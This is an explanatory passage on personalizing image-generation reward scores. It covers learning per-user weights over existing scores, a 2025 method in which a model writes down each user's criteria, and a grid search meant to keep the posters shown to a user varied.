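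A program needs less data from each person if it has less to learn. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) starts with several existing scores for a picture, and learns only how much each one matters to the user:

personal score = λ₁*r*₁ + λ₂*r*₂ + …

Here the *r*s are the existing scores and the λs are the user's weights. The method predicted about 90% of new choices, but the users were simulated, and their preferences followed exactly this formula. Real people may care about something that none of the scores measures. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) avoids a fixed list of scores by having a model write down a user's apparent criteria from a few of their choices, without retraining for each person.

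A search guided only by a personal score would tend to give each user a single kind of poster, even if the score is accurate. A program could instead sort posters into a grid and use the score to find the user's best poster in each cell, such as the best dark one and the best bright one. Someone would still have to choose the cells and decide how far below the user's favourite a poster can score and still be worth showing.
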